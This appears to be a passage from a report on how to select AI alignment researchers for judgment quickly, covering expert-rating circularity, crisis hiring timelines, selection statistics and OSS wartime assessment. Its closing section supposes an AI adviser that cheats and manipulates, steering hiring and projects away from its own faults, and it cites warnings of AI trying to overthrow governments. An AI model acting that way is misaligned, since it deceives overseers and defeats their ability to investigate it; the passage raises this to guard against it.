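Most of these measures depend on the opinions of established researchers, who rate the fellows, grade the plans, review the papers and supply many of the citations. Some people in the alignment community worry that this makes the process circular. If research counts as good because respected researchers approve of it, newcomers gain respect by doing research those people already like, and later become judges themselves. The field can then agree more and more about what is good without getting better at preventing disasters.

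Checking a test against mentors' ratings could badly mislead a selector. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.5 with the real value of fellows' research and at 0.6 with how well it fits the field's current preferences. Suppose also that value and fit are unrelated. A test that measured value perfectly would correlate at 0.5 with the ratings, while a test that perfectly measured only fit would correlate at 0.6. The selector would keep the second test, although its scores are unrelated to the value of the research.

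The circularity objection applies mainly to conceptual research and judgments of importance. If a researcher claims that a monitor catches 90% of attempted sabotage, a rival who dislikes the approach can run the monitor and find that it catches 40%. But no such check exists for the claim that monitoring is the right thing to work on.

Slow recognition also affects who can afford to keep working. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work can't be recognised for years, but offers no solution. A selector who relied only on early recognition would turn away people whose good work is recognised late, and the records would never show the mistake.

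### Judges who disagree, and judgments with dates

One reply is to use judges from different schools of thought. When MATS chooses mentors, it similarly consults experts with a range of views on AI safety. Rocket and colleagues describe the aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", which could pay off even if some approaches fail. In winter 2023–24, about half of the fellows' final presentations were on interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce that share.

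In a taste test, averaging the judges' scores would remove much of the benefit, because a candidate whom one judge considers brilliant and two consider misguided would end up with a mediocre score. A selector could instead admit anyone whom at least one judge rates very highly, but then more people would get in by luck. If three judges' scores were unrelated and each judge could admit their top 10%, about 27% of candidates would get in. To keep the total at 10%, each judge could admit only their top 3.5%. If all three judges share a mistaken assumption, adding more judges from the same field won't reveal it.

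The other reply is to record dated judgments and check them later. Candidates could write down which of several projects they would fund, what they expect each to find and what would change their minds. The selector would store the answers and compare them with what happened one, two and five years later. This can't help with the current round of hiring, but it could eventually show which tests to trust. A few rejected projects, chosen at random, should also go ahead so that the record includes ideas the candidates were wrong to dismiss.

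MATS already has part of such a record in its taste scores for 290 applicants whom no mentor ranked in summer 2026. Some of them will do alignment research anyway, and following them as well as the fellows would reduce the range restriction that makes the earlier results hard to interpret. Researchers from several schools could rate the work without knowing who had passed.

Dated judgments can test some beliefs about systems that nobody has built yet. A candidate might predict that a particular method of detecting deception will stop working on the next generation of models, and the result could be known within a year. Other judgments will take much longer to check, and if someone spends five years on a safeguard against a kind of AI that companies then decide not to build, there may never be a result to compare with their prediction.

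## Can taste be identified fast enough for a crisis?

Crisis hiring means filling alignment roles within days or weeks because dangerous AI capabilities are arriving quickly. Some of the tests described so far take an afternoon or less, but organisations need far longer to turn an applicant into a working researcher. Several people in AI safety now argue there is little time left.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027, and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who leads ARC and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster progress within a year or two and thinks out-of-control AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. In the 80,000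 Hours podcast episode *It’s still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez says a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, and asks listeners who could work on AI safety to apply for several jobs before Christmas. All three are urging people to act, and Rodriguez admits there may turn out to be more time.

Only some of this work needs research taste. Jurkovic thinks most people without technical skills should press AI companies or governments to slow down, and that many technical people should measure AI progress or investigate incidents. He still wants some people on alignment, especially on keeping the first automated AI researchers under control. Hiring for taste in a crisis might therefore mean finding a few dozen people among a large number of volunteers.

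Anthropic has started to recruit experienced people from other fields through its Residency, which offers professors, technical founders and senior engineers a paid placement of six weeks, three months or six months and requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that the most important skills are now framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already do this well. That conflicts with Nanda's impression that taste from another field often transfers badly. If Anthropic is right, thousands of people with good judgment need only a few weeks of background reading. But if their taste transfers badly, hiring them could be risky, because colleagues will tend to defer to a distinguished professor. The Residency limits that risk by having residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so it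 doesn't show whether residents can choose good problems themselves.

### Where the weeks go

The table shows how long recent applicants had to wait.

| Process | From deadline to final decision | From deadline to start of full research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's process, 2025 | 10 weeks | 18 weeks |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 8 to 11 weeks | about 19 weeks |
| Anthropic's fellowships for outside experts, late 2026 | 3 weeks | 11 weeks |

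Testing takes up less than half of Nanda's ten-week selection process. He took 18 days to choose people for the exploration phase, which began 13 days later and lasted just under five weeks. He made his final choice six days after it ended. The successful applicants then waited another 60 days for the research phase. Removing the 13-day and 60-day gaps would save more than ten weeks without changing the test.

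Anthropic's expert fellowships show how fast a large employer can choose candidates. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, applications closed on 28 October and Anthropic expected to make offers by 20 November, after a take-home exercise and discussions with researchers. But these fellows mostly test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own fields, so the process may not look for taste in alignment. The fellows also don't start until 12 January. Anthropic won't sponsor visas for them, which avoids visa delays but excludes many foreign candidates.

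Applicants may also have to wait for a programme to open. Larkin (2026) lists dozens of programmes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* and notes that most recruit once or twice a year, with short application windows. When Rodriguez published her appeal on 30 November, applications to the Residency had closed eight days earlier, and MATS's winter round had closed in September. MATS also runs a residency for researchers with their own long-term agendas, which doesn't reopen until March. Some employers hire all year, but a volunteer who wants to join one of these programmes could wait several months before anyone assesses them.

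Rodriguez reports a calculation by Claire Zabel of the funder Coefficient Giving. If changing careers takes three months and only a year remains, a volunteer has nine useful months. Each further month of delay removes a ninth of that time, or about 11%.

### The hours experts would need

Applicants can all take a test at once, but marking it takes researchers' time. In TASTE, four researchers each spent ten minutes judging a proposal, for a total of about 40 minutes. If each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had submitted one proposal, this method would have taken about 1,470 hours. Ten researchers working on nothing else would need nearly four weeks.

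Those ten researchers are probably the people an alignment team can least spare for a month. At Nanda's rate of an hour and a half a week for each pair of fellows, 1,470 hours would cover 12 weeks of meetings with about 80 pairs, or 160 people.

With one reader per proposal and no discussion, each proposal would take about six minutes and the total would fall to 220 hours. But Baig and colleagues found that researchers judging alone agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance, so this faster version might achieve very little.

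### Choosing 25 people from 500

Suppose 500 people volunteer after a public appeal and an organisation has places for 25 of them, or 5%. Larkin cites a 2026 estimate that the selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10%.

If test scores and research ability both follow a bell curve, the expected advantage of the people hired over the average volunteer is

gain = *r* × *i*

Here *r* is the test's validity, and *i* is how many standard deviations the average score of those selected lies above the average of all applicants. For the top 5%, *i* is about 2.06. The table compares a lottery with tests of validity 0.2 and 0.4.

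| Method | Expected gain in standard deviations | Hires truly in the top tenth | Hires truly below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Validity 0.2 | 0.41 | 19% | 34% |
| Validity 0.4 | 0.83 | 31% | 19% |

A validity of 0.4 is about average for structured interviews. With such a test, eight of the 25 hires would come from the best 50 volunteers, compared with five for the weaker test and two or three for a lottery. The better test would still leave out 42 of the best 50.

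These gains are relative to the average volunteer. An urgent public appeal may attract people who know less about the field than MATS's usual applicants. If the average fell by 0.41 standard deviations, the gain from the weaker test would only offset that drop.

### When a second stage is worth the delay

The organisation could use the weaker test to cut 500 people to 100, then the better test to choose 25 of them. If the two tests make unrelated errors, the expected gain is about 0.77 standard deviations, nearly as much as from giving all 500 the better test. If the better test used TASTE's method of judging proposals, testing 100 people would take about 67 hours of researchers' time, compared with 333 hours for all 500.

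The second stage also takes time, during which nobody has started work. Suppose one standard deviation of ability makes a person's work more valuable by a fraction *s* of what an average volunteer would contribute. Hiring at once gives each person a weekly value of 1 + 0.41*s*, and waiting for the second stage raises it to 1 + 0.77*s*. The second stage is worthwhile if it takes up less than this share of the remaining time:

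0.36*s* / (1 + 0.77*s*)

| Extra value per standard deviation (*s*) | Longest worthwhile delay with 39 weeks left | With 12 weeks left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 weeks | 5 days |
| 50% | 5.1 weeks | 11 days |
| 100% | 7.9 weeks | 17 days |

With nine months left and *s* at 50%, a second stage as long as Nanda's exploration phase roughly breaks even. An extra ten weeks wouldn't be worthwhile in any of these cases. With three months left, the organisation could justify a take-home project and an interview, but only if researchers marked the projects within days.

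Nobody has measured *s* for alignment research, and it surely depends on the job. Someone who carries out another researcher's plan needs some taste, but their supervisor makes the larger choices, so *s* may be about 20%. For someone who decides what a whole team works on, *s* may be above 100%.

Choosing the wrong lead also wastes more work than choosing the wrong assistant. An assistant with poor judgment may waste most of their 13 weeks of work in a quarter, plus some of the supervisor's time. A lead who gives five people a worthless problem wastes 78 weeks of work over a quarter, including the lead's own. The assistant's mistakes tend to show up within days, when a result makes no sense, but the team may not realise for months that the lead chose a bad problem.

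Organisations are also likely to get some of these choices wrong. If one picked the five highest scorers out of 500 as leads using the test with a validity of 0.4, about two of the five would be from the true top tenth. With the weaker test, only about one would be, and each lead would have a 29% chance of being below the volunteers' average. A sensible organisation would therefore hire assistants quickly on weak evidence, but wait for better evidence before letting a newcomer lead.

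### Wartime selection at the OSS

The United States tried rapid selection on a large scale during the Second World War. By late 1943, its wartime intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), was sending people overseas with no professional screening. According to the OSS Assessment Staff's *Assessment of Men* (1948), a visitor praised the British Army's selection boards, and OSS leaders then approved a similar scheme. Six psychologists and psychiatrists received the first candidates within 15 days of the order.

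Groups of about 18 candidates spent three days with the staff on a country estate outside Washington. They had long interviews, took intelligence tests, held debates, went through a stressful interrogation and did outdoor tasks in groups with no appointed leader. When too many candidates arrived, the OSS opened a second station in the city, where the assessment used many of the same procedures but took only one day. The two stations assessed 5,391 people by the end of the war.

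The staff later compared their predictions of job performance with four kinds of reports from overseas. The table gives the correlations, with the number of people in brackets.

| Source of the later judgment | Three-day assessment | One-day assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment staff who visited overseas units | 0.37 (88) | 0.53 (83) |
| Colleagues who had returned home | 0.19 (93) | 0.21 (173) |
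| Commanders' reports | 0.23 (64) | 0.15 (158) |
| Interviewers who reassigned returning personnel | 0.08 (53) | 0.30 (178) |

The staff considered the visits overseas the best check, but admitted that they were more inclined to think so because the correlations were high. The average of all eight figures is 0.26, close to the figure for the weaker test in the example of the 500 volunteers. The reports were unreliable, since the four kinds of report correlated with one another at only 0.46 to 0.59. Even perfect predictions would therefore probably have correlated with them at only about 0.7.

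The staff wrote that none of their statistics showed the system to be "of great value", and they called some of their own explanations for the low correlations "rationalizations". In the units the staff visited, about 8% of the people from the three-day station and 6% from the one-day station proved unsatisfactory, though the staff thought 10% was nearer the truth for the three-day station. Without comparable figures for people who weren't assessed, these rates don't show how many failures the system prevented.

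The extra two days don't seem to have made the predictions more accurate. The one-day station's predictions were more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the three-day station had a harder task. About 43% of its candidates were meant to work behind enemy lines, compared with 15% at the one-day station. The staff's explanation was that they knew too little about the jobs, in which case learning more about the candidates wouldn't have helped.

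Many people also did different work overseas from the job they had been assessed for. Among those from the three-day station who did the job they had been assessed for, predictions correlated with returning colleagues' ratings at 0.39, compared with 0.19 for everyone from that station. The higher figure is based on only 31 people, but the one-day station's correlation also rose, from 0.21 to 0.29. An alignment organisation could easily apply this by deciding, before it tests anyone, whether a post involves choosing problems, designing experiments or mainly running them.

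The staff still recommended three-day assessments wherever possible, so that psychologists could use the extra observations to learn how character relates to performance. That is a good reason for longer assessments in peacetime, but an organisation with 12 weeks left can't wait for the research.

The OSS was choosing agents, writers and office staff, so its results are weak evidence about research taste. They suggest that even several days of expert observation can produce only modestly accurate predictions when the jobs are unfamiliar and keep changing. Alignment jobs in a crisis would probably also be unfamiliar and keep changing.

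### Assessing people before the crisis

A reserve list would avoid most of the delay. An organisation would assess people while it still had months, rank them for specific kinds of work, and call them when it needed them. It could use slow tests, such as a 20-hour project, and ask candidates for predictions with set dates, which it could check while they were on the list.

Larkin reports that nearly every programme has an expression-of-interest form. Those forms identify interested people, but a reserve list also needs evidence of how good they are. MATS and Anthropic already have such evidence about many people. By early 2026, MATS had supported more than 500 researchers, about 80% of whom now work in AI safety or security. Calling them up would mostly move researchers from one safety team to another. The other 20%, perhaps 100 people, would be an obvious place to start, though some will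 have left because the work didn't suit them.

Some people on the list will be unavailable when they are needed. If half of the 500 volunteers were unavailable, the organisation would be choosing 25 from 250. With a validity of 0.4, the expected gain would fall from 0.83 to 0.70 standard deviations if the best people were as available as the rest. They would probably be less available, because other employers want them too. An organisation could pay people on the list a retainer and ask them every few months whether they could start within a week.

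References are the fastest evidence about people who aren't on any list, because a former colleague has already spent months watching them work. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) gives a reference check as the last of the Residency's four stages, after a recruiter's call, a technical assessment and a research discussion. The OSS's experience is a reason to use references cautiously. Commanders put 76% of their people in the top two of five categories and only 2% in the lowest, and returning colleagues' ratings of the same person had a reliability of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

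Asking several referees should help. If one person's opinion has a reliability of 0.38, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.65 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Calling three referees for 15 minutes each would take 75 hours for 100 shortlisted candidates, about as long as judging their proposals by TASTE's method. The caller should ask for specific decisions the candidate made, such as stopping a project early or raising an objection that later proved right, because general praise doesn't distinguish between candidates.

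Senior outsiders may also have years of dated judgments in old grant applications, design documents and arguments with colleagues. A selector could read three of these in an hour and check how the judgments turned out. Candidates would send their successes, so the selector should ask for everything they proposed in a particular year. Nobody seems to have tested whether this method predicts success in alignment, but it requires no new exercise and gives candidates little opportunity to use AI help.

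### Hiring before the evidence is complete

An organisation could use a quick test only to reject the weakest volunteers. This makes sense if assessors recognise bad research more reliably than they pick out the best, as the studies of peer review suggest. The OSS Assessment Staff similarly recommended standardised tests for eliminating clearly unsuitable people and realistic exercises for finding unusual talent.

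Rejecting the bottom fifth saves time at the next stage but achieves little else. At a validity of 0.2, it raises the average ability of the remaining volunteers by only 0.07 standard deviations and loses about six of the best 50. It also leaves 400 people for 25 places.

Short paid trials let people start working while the organisation is still judging them, so the delay does much less harm. At the Residency's advertised rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, six weeks' pay is about $40,000 to $58,000 per person. Trying out 100 people to keep 25 would cost $4 million to $5.8 million. An AI company could easily afford that, but each resident also has a mentor. An hour a week with each of 100 residents would take 600 hours over six weeks, more than it would take to judge proposals from all 500 volunteers.

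The Anthropic Fellows Program shows that trials of this kind can supply staff. More than 200 people have done a four-month fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows went on to join it full time. It doesn't say how many of the others it turned down and how many preferred to work elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure how selective the trial was. Fellows choose among projects that mentors pitch and then shape the projects with them, so the company sees some of their judgment. A four-month trial would take up nearly half of Zabel's nine months, but fellows do research during that time.

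### Putting newcomers under a few proven leads

Organisations may not need taste in everyone they hire. Nanda observes that taste is slow to gain, but it is quick to use. A researcher with good judgment can tell in ten minutes that an experiment won't settle the question, and save a less experienced colleague two weeks of work. A crisis team could perhaps choose newcomers mainly for execution and have a few leads decide what they work on.

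At Nanda's rate, the 25 people hired from the 500 volunteers would form about 13 groups and need 19.5 hours of meetings a week, or about five hours for each of four leads. Over 12 weeks, the meetings would take 234 hours, compared with 333 hours to judge one proposal from each volunteer. An organisation short of experienced researchers might do better to choose newcomers with a quicker test and use the time it saves for supervision.

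Nanda's record gives this plan some support. By his account, all his recent fellows have published their project at a leading machine learning conference, though many arrived with little interpretability experience. But he chose them through a demanding process and expects them to work independently. A weak or dependent newcomer would need far more than 45 minutes of a lead's time each week. Leads also have to read drafts and answer messages outside the meetings.

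The main objection is that very few people have good enough judgment for newcomers to rely on. Most of them already run teams, and in a crisis their employers would also want them to investigate incidents and advise on whether to release a model. Assigning ten newcomers to each of them could slow down an organisation's best research. More recruiting would make this worse, since every new hire needs some attention from the same people.

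Rodriguez's account suggests a different shortage. She says many safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people, and that substantial funding is available for good projects. She describes the people they want as those who already understand the field and can direct their own work. Both accounts can therefore be true, since organisations may have plenty of applicants but too few who can lead.

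MATS, which has worked with more than 100 mentors since late 2021, gives a rough upper estimate. If 30 of them had proven judgment and could each spare six hours a week, they could supervise 120 pairs at Nanda's rate, which would be plenty for a few dozen hires or even a couple of hundred. If only five could do it, they could supervise 20 pairs, and the 25 hires would take up most of their time. Nobody knows whether 30 or five is closer to the truth, partly because nobody has a good measure of taste in established researchers either.

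Relying on a few leads also means that dozens of people will repeat any mistake those leads make. An organisation could reduce this risk by choosing leads who disagree about which problems matter, and by letting newcomers appeal to a second lead when they think a project is pointless.

### What AI models could do

AI models could save some of the experts' time by making the first cut. They can read 500 proposals in minutes, but even Fable 5, the best model in TASTE, matched researchers' preferences on only 60% of pairs. Comparing every pair among 500 proposals would take 124,750 comparisons, so a selector would probably have the model score each proposal instead. When Baig and colleagues tried this, Fable 5's scores put the proposals in the researchers' preferred order 58% of the time, but only 46% of the time when the model had little time to reason.

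An agreement rate of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 with the experts' opinions, under the bell-curve formula used for peer reviewers. If those opinions predicted later research with a correlation of 0.4, and the model's judgments predicted it only through their agreement with the experts, the model's validity would be about 0.10. Choosing the top 25 of 500 this way would give an expected gain of 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is optimistic because Baig and colleagues kept only the easier pairs. Still, the gain might be worth having when the alternative is a lottery, since it takes almost no expert time. The selector would have to stop volunteers from using the same model to improve their proposals.

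Models' judgment may be more useful after people have been hired. In TasteVal, the strongest models chose experiments at least as well as the best human experts when the problem was fixed and the score could be trusted. A new hire could discuss experiments with a model every day and save the weekly meeting with the lead for what models do less reliably, such as deciding whether the problem matters and whether the measurements mean what the team thinks they do.

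In a crisis, though, the best available adviser might be the system the team is trying to investigate. Christiano warns that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. A model like that could recommend candidates who are unlikely to notice its faults, or steer a project away from those faults, and each piece of advice might look reasonable. The team could reduce this risk by using an older model or one from another company, or by having researchers judge a random sample of the volunteers the model rejected.

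Better models would also change how leads spend their time. If models can carry out experiments and choose most of them, a lead might achieve more by spending an hour and a half a week directing AI agents than by spending it supervising two newcomers. The organisation would then want fewer assistants, and a mistake in choosing its leads would affect even more of the research.
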